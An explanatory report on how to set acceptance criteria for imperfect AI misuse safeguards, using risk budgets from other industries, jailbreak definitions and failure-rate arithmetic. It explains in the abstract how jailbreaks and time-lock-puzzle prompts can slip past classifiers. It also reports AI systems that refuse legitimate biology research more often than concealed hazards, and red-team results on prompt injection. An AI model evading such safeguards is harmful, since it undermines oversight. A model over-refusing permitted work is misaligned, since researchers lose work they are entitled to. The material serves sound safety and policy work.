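# Acceptance criteria for AI safeguards that can never be perfect

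## What it means to accept an imperfect safeguard

An acceptance criterion for an AI safeguard is a rule, fixed before testing starts, that sets what to measure, what result is acceptable, and what evidence is required to deploy a system. Developers need one when they have trained a model that could help someone do serious damage, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network, and have added safeguards to block that use. The safeguards will sometimes fail, but the developer still has to decide whether to deploy the model. Holding it back also prevents beneficial uses, because a model that can help design a toxin can usually help design the antidote.

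Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. An input classifier, a separate program usually smaller than the model, screens what the user sends, and an output classifier screens what the model writes back. Either can cut the exchange off. Slower monitoring checks conversations afterwards, and the developer can close the accounts of people it flags. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, first published a plan in October 2024 that remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). The plan has four layers: access controls for different users, real-time classifiers, more thorough monitoring after the event, and a procedure for quickly finding and patching new jailbreaks. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, adds an earlier measure, filtering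 the training data to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Forum does not name a best combination because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a handful, while a universal one works across a wide range of harmful requests. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks because a project like building a weapon raises many questions, and an attacker with a universal jailbreak doesn't have to find a new one for each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, counts a jailbreak as universal if it consistently works on a majority of the target questions in one domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) requires a success rate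 above 75% in at least one of the domains tested. A technique that consistently worked on 60% of the biology questions would meet the first definition but not the second, so a criterion of "no universal jailbreaks" means little unless it defines the term.

When a model acts as an agent and reads web pages or emails for a user, instructions hidden in that material can make it act against the user. This is called prompt injection, and here too a developer has to decide how much failure to tolerate.

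### Why perfection cannot be the criterion

The people who build safeguards do not expect perfection. Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust". In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its own standard against misuse for known chemical and biological weapons, but cannot guarantee that it will do so against attackers who continually adapt. These judgments come from experience, while two theoretical papers prove that certain kinds of filter cannot work in every case.

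In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied filters that judge a text by its meaning. They start from Rice's theorem, the computer science result that no general procedure can decide from a program's description whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Language models read and write programs, so no filter can reliably pick out all the harmful ones. Glukhov and colleagues concede that this does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory and handle texts of limited length, so they prove a second theorem for texts of at most *n* tokens (the word fragments that models process).

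That theorem assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output when a user asks, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden after transformation if the recipient knows how to reverse it. If a filter permits some texts and forbids others, some reversible transformation turns forbidden texts into permitted ones. The filter therefore cannot rule out that a user will turn an innocent text back into a forbidden one. If it must forbid everything that might be forbidden content in disguise, it must forbid every text. A filter that meets this requirement therefore permits either every text or none.

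The premise about the model is not quite true of models on their own, which make mistakes in such work, though Glukhov and colleagues point out that tools such as code interpreters close much of the gap. The larger reservation is that their theorem applies only to a filter that has to be certain. Every filter in actual use blocks what is probably harmful and accepts that it will sometimes block harmless content or miss harmful content, so the theorem does not cover it.

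Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, asked whether a filter that is cheaper to run than the model can catch every harmful prompt. Their tool is the time-lock puzzle, a way of sealing a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation, however many machines work on it in parallel. The best-known version rests on computing

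r^(2^t) mod n,

where *n* is the product of two large secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes has a shortcut. Anyone else must square *t* times, one squaring after another. If *t* is within the model's means and beyond the filter's, the filter cannot distinguish a prompt that contains such a puzzle from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

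The result depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The filter must have far less computing time than the model and lack full access to the model's internals. The model must also recover the hidden message and obey it. Ball and colleagues admit that this behaviour is contrived, but in their defence they cite a 2016 theft of more than 60 million dollars from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, which exploited a weakness that experts had regarded as a theoretical edge case. Two further theorems drop the limit on the filter's computing time, but only for models that share a secret with the attacker or publish a key the attacker can use.

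A separate theorem covers output filters and applies even when the filter has more computing power than the model. It assumes that neither has access to the standard by which an answer counts as harmful. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem is therefore more relevant to a business plan with harmful long-run effects, for example, than to an explicit recipe for a poison.

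Neither paper quantifies how hard it is to find a working attack, which is what a developer most needs to know for deployment. Ball and colleagues show that adversarial prompts are easy to generate, but only for a model built to decode them. For a model that a company sells, the proofs don't establish whether an attacker would need an afternoon or a year. The proofs also don't cover some defences. The classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues, for example, partly read the internal activations of the model they guard, so they are not the purely external filters that the theorem addresses. Glukhov and colleagues draw a practical lesson from computer security, where many problems have no complete solution and practitioners manage them with access controls and user monitoring.

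### The parts of a criterion

If some failures are certain, an acceptance criterion has to specify how many are acceptable, and of what kind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how safety-critical industries do this by multiplying the severity of a harm by its likelihood and comparing the result with a limit for a specific setting. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger protective measures. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds are proxies that don't measure risk itself, which makes the protective measures harder to justify and calibrate. A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when a safeguard is needed, but not to judge whether the safeguard is good enough.

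Suppose that people make twenty serious attempts a year to cause large-scale harm with an invented AI system, the example assistant. A serious attempt is one actor's sustained effort, which may include many separate tries at getting past the safeguard. Each successful attempt kills 100 people. A usable acceptance criterion for this system would have eight parts.

| Part | What it fixes | For the example assistant (invented) |
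|---|---|---|
| Harm | The outcome to prevent | An attack that kills about 100 people |
| Attacker | Skills, money and patience | A small group without specialist training |
| Access | How the attacker reaches the model | An ordinary paid account |
| Baseline | What the attacker could do anyway | Search engines and older models |
| Metric | What testers count | Share of serious attempts that succeed |
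| Threshold | The level that passes | A number written down before the tests |
| Evidence rule | Which tests count, and how to treat doubt | Outside testers; take the pessimistic end of the error range |
| Who decides | Who may declare it passed | A named person who did not build the safeguard |

Changing the attacker a safeguard must stop can change whether it passes. Anthropic's policy has one threshold for models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns well-resourced teams, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A safeguard could easily stop someone with a science degree but not such a team. The result can also depend on how the attacker gets access to the model. *Towards a Common Standard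 for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the London research nonprofit GovAI, recommends that developers report on each major deployment configuration separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms and access tiers.

The last row of the table is the least technical and perhaps the most contested. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, observe that new legislation increasingly uses these documents to hold companies to account. A threshold that a company chose for itself can therefore gain legal weight. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" that its safeguards are hard to circumvent, but acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what good risk assessment looks like. It concludes that third parties should probably determine which arguments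 are adequate. When nobody has set such standards beforehand, people make them up under pressure. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes government officials doing this when they feared that users could get around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

### Five steps from a policy to a decision

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models before and after release, has published a procedure for filling in these parts. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises the procedure in five steps, and the underlying paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers.

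1. State the requirement. Most companies already have a usage policy that forbids, for example, malicious cyberattacks. The developer rewrites this as a demand on the safeguards: they must prevent users from being able to carry out such attacks with the model. The change looks small, but a rule for users has become a claim about a system, and testers can refute a claim. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and the assumptions it makes.
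2. Establish a plan. The developer lists its safeguards, which may be system safeguards (they stop someone with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model), access safeguards (they keep that person out altogether) or maintenance safeguards (they keep the other two effective over time). Protection against theft of the model is outside the procedure.
3. Document the evidence. This can include attacks by a red team, meaning people or programs employed to defeat the safeguards, as well as tests on existing collections of prompts and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of the evidence or at least review it.
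4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can wear down a safeguard that was robust at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will go on meeting it. The institute would like developers to show this justification to outside critics and to publish it, with redactions if need be.

The order of the steps is itself a protection, because a developer that writes down its requirement before it sees test results cannot quietly choose one that the results happen to satisfy. But the procedure sets no numerical threshold, so a company with a weak requirement could follow all five steps faithfully and end up with a safeguard that is well documented but weak. GovAI's researchers say that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective. Timm and colleagues call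 the right level of robustness "a complex question" and settle for a minimum standard: a model should resist readily available attacks by using defences that other companies already use. They add that a model can meet this standard and still be insecure.

### Absolute risk and added risk

The baseline usually gets too little attention. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute risk, the total amount, from marginal risk, the difference from some baseline. "Added risk" is a plainer name for marginal risk.

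Suppose, for this calculation only, that 1% of serious attempts succeed with the example assistant and its safeguards. That gives 20 × 0.01 × 100 = 20 expected deaths a year. Suppose also that the same people would succeed 0.1% of the time with only 2023 technology and 0.9% with the models rival companies now offer. The developer has set a limit of 10 deaths a year.

| What the developer subtracts | Expected deaths without the assistant | Deaths that count | Verdict |
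|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (absolute risk) | – | 20 | Hold back |
| The world of 2023 | 2 | 18 | Hold back |
| The world with today's rival models | 18 | 2 | Deploy |

The model, the safeguard and the attackers are the same in every row. For a given limit, measuring added risk instead of absolute risk can only make the test easier to pass, unless the new system somehow leaves attackers worse off than before. How strict a limit is therefore depends on its baseline.

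There are good reasons to count only the risk that AI adds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this for harms that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, provided that developers express the increase in absolute numbers, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same case for models that anyone can download. If such a model only offers what people can already get cheaply and easily elsewhere, releasing it adds little risk. Williams and colleagues point out that added risk is also easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare for reliable estimates of total risk.

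Measuring a model's added risk becomes a problem when the baseline includes other AI models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that total risk could then grow exponentially, because each release is compared with a world that is already more dangerous. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the eventual result, in which each model's added risk looks safe but the total risk is unacceptable. Using the invented figures above, ten companies could each add 2 deaths a year and all pass.

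The claim that a second weakly safeguarded model adds no risk when one is already available needs support. Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which the total risk of misuse would stay the same: attackers know about the weaker model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing extra from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. They also note that an airline would struggle to persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

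Anthropic's policy shows why companies are still drawn to comparing themselves with rivals. An earlier version committed the company to reducing the absolute risk of its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its rivals did. The company dropped that commitment in the current version, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a plausible description of competition, but it does not reduce the remaining risk, and a rival's carelessness is a poor standard for judging a safeguard.

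A baseline fixed at a past date avoids this creep. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists such static historical standards as one of two approaches. Anthropic, in its threshold for novel weapons, gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example baseline. The comparison becomes more hypothetical each year, but a fixed baseline still seems better for limits on total harm, and a developer can always report the comparison with current rivals alongside it.

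### The price of strictness

A classifier typically gives each exchange a score and blocks those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off stops more attacks, but also blocks more legitimate requests from students, doctors and chemists. If a criterion limited only missed attacks, a model that refuses everything would meet it. Glukhov and colleagues make the milder point that a system confined to answers approved in advance would return no unexpected output, but would lose much of its usefulness.

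In practice, developers often decide first how many ordinary requests a safeguard may refuse or flag. Cunningham and colleagues set the cut-offs for several of their test systems so that the classifiers refused or flagged 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations, then had red teams measure robustness. Their previous system had refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its use. The new one flagged 0.05%, or 500 requests per million instead of 3,800.

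Averages of this sort hide which users are wrongly blocked most often. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the earlier system wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers did better at the same level of robustness, so some of these errors reflect the quality of the classifier and may become less common over time.

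Working biologists fared worse in 2026. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard, such as a harmless-sounding request to produce a protein that turns out to be a toxin. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the research tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused legitimate work more often than concealed threats. The two rates rose together across systems (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that the systems differed much more in how sensitive they were to biological vocabulary than in how well they recognised danger. Most refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model could reason about the task. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the research tasks and the model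 itself declined 4%.

The hazardous tasks contained hidden dangers, not jailbreaks, so they reveal little about resistance to a determined attacker. Wintermute and colleagues do not claim that an ideal system would accept every research task, since many could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. They think the spread shows that providers have not agreed on how much research value to trade for safety, and they would hold an open consumer assistant to a different standard from a platform for verified scientists. GovAI likewise recommends trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers, with extra oversight to compensate, and wants developers to publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts. A complete criterion therefore limits both the harm that gets through and the legitimate work that is blocked.

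### Four standards

Developers and researchers express "robust enough" in four main ways. One is a risk budget, the largest residual risk (expected harm that remains with the safeguard in place) that the developer accepts. The budget is set in units such as deaths a year and divided among the routes by which harm could occur. It does not show whether any particular safeguard stays within the limit.

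Time-to-break and attack cost measure how hard a safeguard is to defeat. Time-to-break is the working time a stated kind of attacker needs to defeat it. Attack cost is the money, labour and computing that attacker must use, plus the risk of being caught. Both build on the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the safeguard in a stated test. None of these figures is good or bad by itself, because a time-to-break of forty hours might deter nearly everyone who would misuse one model but hardly anyone who would misuse another.

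A safety case connects the measurements to the limit through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues say that current evaluations produce a patchwork of evidence that is hard to connect to real decisions. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents their work as an answer to this problem. In the example safety case, a hypothetical developer has a red team attack its safeguards, uses the results to estimate how much effort evasion takes, and feeds the estimate into a quantitative model of uplift, the harm the AI system adds beyond what the same people could do without it.

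## Setting a residual risk budget

Regulators of factories, reactors and aircraft have quantified tolerable harm for decades, and most proposals for an AI risk budget borrow from them.

### Where other industries got their numbers

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks of death into three bands. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 account of how it makes decisions, starts the top band at a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom someone else imposes the risk. HSE treats risks above those limits as unacceptable whatever their benefits, save in exceptional cases. It considers risks below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. It tolerates risks in the middle band for the sake of their benefits, provided that whoever creates them keeps them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding precautions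 until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. For such comparisons, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, and higher where people are especially averse to the risk.

HSE published the first version of this approach in 1988, for nuclear power, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose the limit of 1 in 1,000 because high-risk groups already faced about that much risk. HSE concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". Even in construction, about 1 worker in 21,000 died in 1999–2000, far below that limit. HSE calls the figures guidelines to interpret with common sense.

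HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident with 50 or more deaths at a single major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure comes from the case of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

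In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tied its safety goals to risks that people already live with. An average person near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no greater than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. The plant should likewise add no more than 0.1% to the surrounding population's risk of cancer death from all other causes. The goals shaped decisions about which safety improvements to demand of existing plants, but four decades later they are still a policy statement and not a regulation. In *Part 53*, the Breakthrough Institute complains that the 2026 licensing framework for new reactors refers to the goals without codifying them, and so lacks a single standard for "safe enough". Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, as Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* explains. Some fixed limits remain, including a radiation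 dose of 25 rem over two hours for the accidents that a reactor's design must withstand, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote in 1988 that an aircraft failure which would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this limit comes from a target of less than one accident from system failures in 10 million hours. Designers assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and allot each a hundredth of the total. The aviation training firm Sassofia (2024) says the European standard means that nobody should expect such a failure in the whole operating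 life of all aeroplanes of one type.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 circular, is guidance, so manufacturers may show compliance by other means. Its exemption of cabin safety equipment from probability calculations matters for AI. So many factors can lead to an evacuation that the FAA could not work out the probability of the situations in which this equipment has to work. The agency instead requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

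The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as a device that shuts a valve when pressure in a tank rises too far. A subcommittee prepared the text and put it to a vote, according to a draft of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997). The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a system that acts only when something goes wrong, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a presentation from a trade association, gives these ranges:

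| Level | How often the system may fail when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Systems in constant use have hourly limits instead. For SIL 4, the instrument maker PR electronics gives a range of one failure in 100 million hours to one in a billion. A plant's owner still has to decide which level a hazard requires, and one part of the standard gives example methods for doing so. Failure on demand is the closest of these measures to what an AI developer needs, since a safeguard also matters only when someone tries to misuse the model.

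Few of these numbers came from systematically weighing costs and benefits. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung reviewed limits across several industries and found that most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries. Perhaps as a result, many regulators set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million a year. Limits for accidents with many deaths vary much more. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly chance becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and at 1 in a billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

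### Proposals for AI

AI companies have mostly described the harm they worry about without saying what probability of it they would accept. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, criticizes "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in companies' thresholds for biological weapons, for identifying the right concern without giving a number that anyone could enforce consistently. OpenAI has gone a little further by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI partial credit for this definition but scores it only 16% overall for setting a risk tolerance, since the company does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to the definition.

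Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define a risk threshold in terms of likelihood and severity, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. They argue that a risk threshold allows a company to compare cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit and makes it more likely to act on its own estimates. But they consider estimates of AI risk still too unreliable for a risk threshold to settle a decision alone, so they would use it only to inform one. Crossing the threshold might, for example, oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

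They also warn that a firm limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One of their remedies is to break a scenario into steps and give each to a different assessor, so that the person estimating how easily someone could acquire a pathogen does not also estimate how easily they could release it.

The nonprofit SaferAI has since published a method for producing such estimates, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The researchers choose a set of scenarios and split each into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They estimate these factors for a world with little or no AI and ask experts how the factors would change if a model reached a given score on a given benchmark. They then draw thousands of random samples from the experts' ranges to get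 a distribution of total harm. This lets them make statements such as "there is a 90% chance that yearly damage exceeds a billion dollars", which someone can compare with a limit.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried this on nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts helped cover the rest. The simulated experts agreed closely with the humans on probabilities, but they often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers, and they were more confident. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet.

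In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) derived a requirement for safeguards. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, and calculated that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion if any customer could use it through a public interface. Their benchmark was $1 billion a year, a figure taken from Californian and New York laws on catastrophic risk, which apply it to a single incident rather than a yearly total. To stay below it, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what public access allows.

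They acknowledge that the 1.5% has little support. The 500 billion has a 90% confidence interval from 100 billion to 1 trillion, and the attack volumes, success rates and effects of restricting access are their own illustrative guesses. They also leave out any help AI gives defenders. They firmly defend only one conclusion, that public access to such a model exceeds the benchmark across that whole interval. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to set any limit, and assigned no values to the number of attempts or the casualties.

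### Working backwards for the example assistant

The example assistant can have those missing values because it is invented. As before, people make 20 serious attempts a year and each success kills 100. This time, suppose that an average of 0.082% of attempts succeed without the assistant, and 0.57% succeed with it when it has no safeguards. The unguarded assistant then adds

20 × 100 × (0.0057 − 0.00082) ≈ 9.8 expected deaths a year.

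Ziosi and colleagues use "inherent risk" to mean the risk before any protective measures. Suppose the developer has budgeted 0.2 expected deaths a year for this route to harm. If attackers who defeat the safeguard get the assistant's full benefit and those who fail get none, the expected added deaths a year are 9.8 times the share of serious attempts that succeed. That share can be at most 0.2 ÷ 9.8, or about 2%.

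With 20 attempts a year, a 2% limit allows attackers to defeat the safeguards roughly twice every five years. Nearly all of those attackers would still fail to kill anyone, because building and using a weapon is hard even with help. The limit applies to whole attempts, however many prompts each contains.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs:

| Invented assumptions | Added deaths a year, unguarded | Serious attempts that may defeat the safeguard | SIL with that failure range |
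|---|---|---|---|
| 20 attempts, 100 deaths per success | 9.8 | 2% | SIL 1 |
| 200 attempts, 100 deaths per success | 98 | 0.2% | SIL 2 |
| 20 attempts, 10,000 deaths per success | 976 | 0.02% | SIL 3 |
| 200 attempts, 10,000 deaths per success | 9,760 | 0.002% | SIL 4 |

Raising the assumed death toll from 100 to 10,000 makes the requirement a hundred times stricter, even if the model and the safeguard stay the same. A developer therefore can't judge whether its safeguard is good enough until it has decided whether the harm it fears is a poisoning or an epidemic.

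The calculation also relies on an average. People persistent and skilled enough to defeat the safeguard are probably better than average at the rest of the project too. If so, 2% is too generous, and a proper uplift model would have to account for the variation among attackers. The calculation also errs in the other direction, because it ignores the months that failed attackers may waste on the safeguard instead of working on the weapon.

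HSE's limit for large accidents suggests that a budget of 0.2 deaths a year is not unreasonably strict. At 100 deaths per attack, the budget allows one added attack every 500 years, which is ten times as often as HSE would tolerate an accident with 50 or more deaths at one industrial site. Meeting that limit would cut the budget to 0.02 deaths a year and the permitted defeats to 0.2%. The comparison is rough, because HSE says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and the assistant is a worldwide service. HSE's limits for individuals are too loose to help set the budget. Spread over eight billion people, even the 9.8 deaths a year from the unguarded assistant give each person a risk of about 1 in 800 million, far below the 1 in a million that HSE calls broadly acceptable.

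Under the ALARP principle, a developer that met the budget would still have to consider further precautions. At HSE's 2001 value for preventing a death, removing the last 0.2 deaths a year is worth £200,000 a year. The developer could refuse a precaution that achieved this only if it cost grossly more than that.

### Dividing the budget

The 0.2 covers one route. The same company may face others, such as a different kind of weapon, a thief who copies the model, or a prompt injection that makes a customer's agent act against the customer. If each route had its own 0.2, the total would grow with every route added. It makes more sense to fix the total first and divide it among the routes, as aviation does with its 100 failure conditions.

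The shares need not be equal or permanent. American regulators of rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: flying debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues describe how the regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed, and the switch simplified licensing. A combined limit also lets an operator accept more of one danger if it reduces another. An AI developer could do the same, allocating more of its risk budget to routes that are expensive to close and less to those that a cheap classifier handles well.

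The list of routes is the weak point. Aviation's figure of 100 is an assumption, but engineers can count an aircraft's parts. People keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, so a developer may miss some routes. If there are twice as many as it counted, the total risk may be twice what it intended. Reserving part of the budget for unknown routes would help, although the developer would also have to guess how much to reserve.

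### Objections to the method

The analogy with other industries is weakest when it comes to attackers. Sassofia (2023) notes that the aviation definition of an outside "event" covers gusts, lightning and bird strikes but not sabotage. Unlike valves, attackers can learn from earlier failures, so a jailbreak that took one of them months to find may work for the next in minutes. The twenty attempts in the example are then no longer independent trials with a 2% chance each, and the safeguard might stop all of them one year and none the next. The SIL column in the table shows only how small the permitted failure rate is. A safeguard that fails in 2% of tests does not warrant the confidence that engineers place in a SIL 1 device, whose hardware failures are random and which they can retest at intervals. A developer can still use a budget against adaptive attackers, but each measurement soon goes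 out of date.

The number of attempts is also hard to estimate. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues found that experts differed far more about quantities, such as how many people would attack and how often, than about probabilities. Red teams can measure how often a safeguard fails, but not how many people want to cause a massacre. Expected deaths rise in proportion to the number of attempts, so if the true figure is 200 attempts a year, a safeguard that only just meets the 2% limit allows 2 added deaths a year instead of 0.2.

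Very different risks can also have the same expected value. One attack with 100 deaths every 500 years and one with 10,000 deaths every 50,000 years both average 0.2 deaths a year. Many people would consider the larger attack worse, and so do some regulators. The Dutch nuclear limit divides the permitted probability by the square of the number of deaths, so an accident ten times as large has to be a hundred times less likely. In this example, that rule would allow a 10,000-death attack only once in 5 million years and cut the permitted share of defeats from 0.02% to 0.0002%. No test could establish such a figure directly. For harms on that scale, the FAA's approach to evacuation equipment looks like the better model, because it requires specific protections instead of a probability.

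The total risk also depends on other developers. Suppose ten companies offer equally helpful assistants, each company's safeguard fails in 2% of serious attempts, and every attacker tries all ten. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. That means 1.8 added deaths a year, nine times the budget that each company has met. Shared weaknesses would lower the figure, because the same attackers would then get through everywhere. Keeping the total at 0.2 deaths a year would require each company to hold its failure rate to about 0.2%, but no company can impose that on the rest. Google DeepMind, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, says its framework protects society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

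Lastly, the people who might die have had no say in the risk budget. At Canvey Island, ministers answerable to Parliament accepted the risk. Under the EU's Code of Practice for AI, companies define their own criteria for accepting risk, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that no major jurisdiction has publicly set acceptable failure rates. The paper argues that engineers cannot decide what those rates should be and that companies should not certify themselves. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, since the harm would fall mostly on outsiders, but they prefer thresholds set by companies to none at all.

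Their reason is that companies already make this choice whenever they release a model. If the example assistant went on sale with a safeguard that fails in 10% of serious attempts, its developer would have accepted about one expected death a year, whether or not anyone there had calculated it. Critics can at least challenge a guess if it is stated. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is hard to refute, whereas a forecast of a tenfold rise can be checked against next year's losses.

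This is a good reason to publish the inputs, but a much weaker reason to let the output decide a release, because a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. Developers should publish a range and design for its strict end. If the developer of the example assistant believes there are between 2 and 200 serious attempts a year, its limit on defeats is between 20% and 0.2%, and it should build for 0.2%. Publishing the range also lets anyone who thinks 200 is too high dispute that estimate directly.

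## Thresholds on how often the safeguard fails

The 2% limit for the example assistant applies to serious attempts, but testers usually count single tries and report the share that succeed, called the attack success rate. That rate depends on the attackers, the tasks and the counting rule as well as on the safeguard.

A safeguard's measured failure rate can change fourfold depending on which attempts are counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 AI models. Participants held 271,588 chats, submitted 67,634 of them to the organisers for judging, and succeeded in 8,648, which is 3.2% of chats or 12.8% of submissions. Participants saw the model's reply before deciding whether to submit, so the higher figure partly reflects how well they could recognise a success. These results would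 meet a criterion of "below 5%" only if the rate were calculated per chat.

### From one try to a serious attempt

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a filter blocks 99% of tries, an attacker who makes 69 independent tries is more likely than not to get through, because the chance that the filter blocks all of them is 0.99^69, or just under one half. Someone could type that many prompts in an afternoon.

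| Failure rate per try | Chance of a success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.002% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

Suppose each serious attempt on the example assistant contains 1,000 independent tries. The limit on the failure rate per serious attempt was about 2% (2.05% before rounding), which allows a failure rate per try of about 0.002%, or one in 48,000. On the IEC 61508 scale, the requirement is SIL 1 when measured per serious attempt, but SIL 4, the strictest level, when measured per try.

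A threshold on the failure rate per try means little without the number of tries an attacker gets. The developer has some control over that number. If account bans stopped every attacker after 50 tries instead of 1,000, the permitted failure rate per try would rise twentyfold, to about 0.04%.

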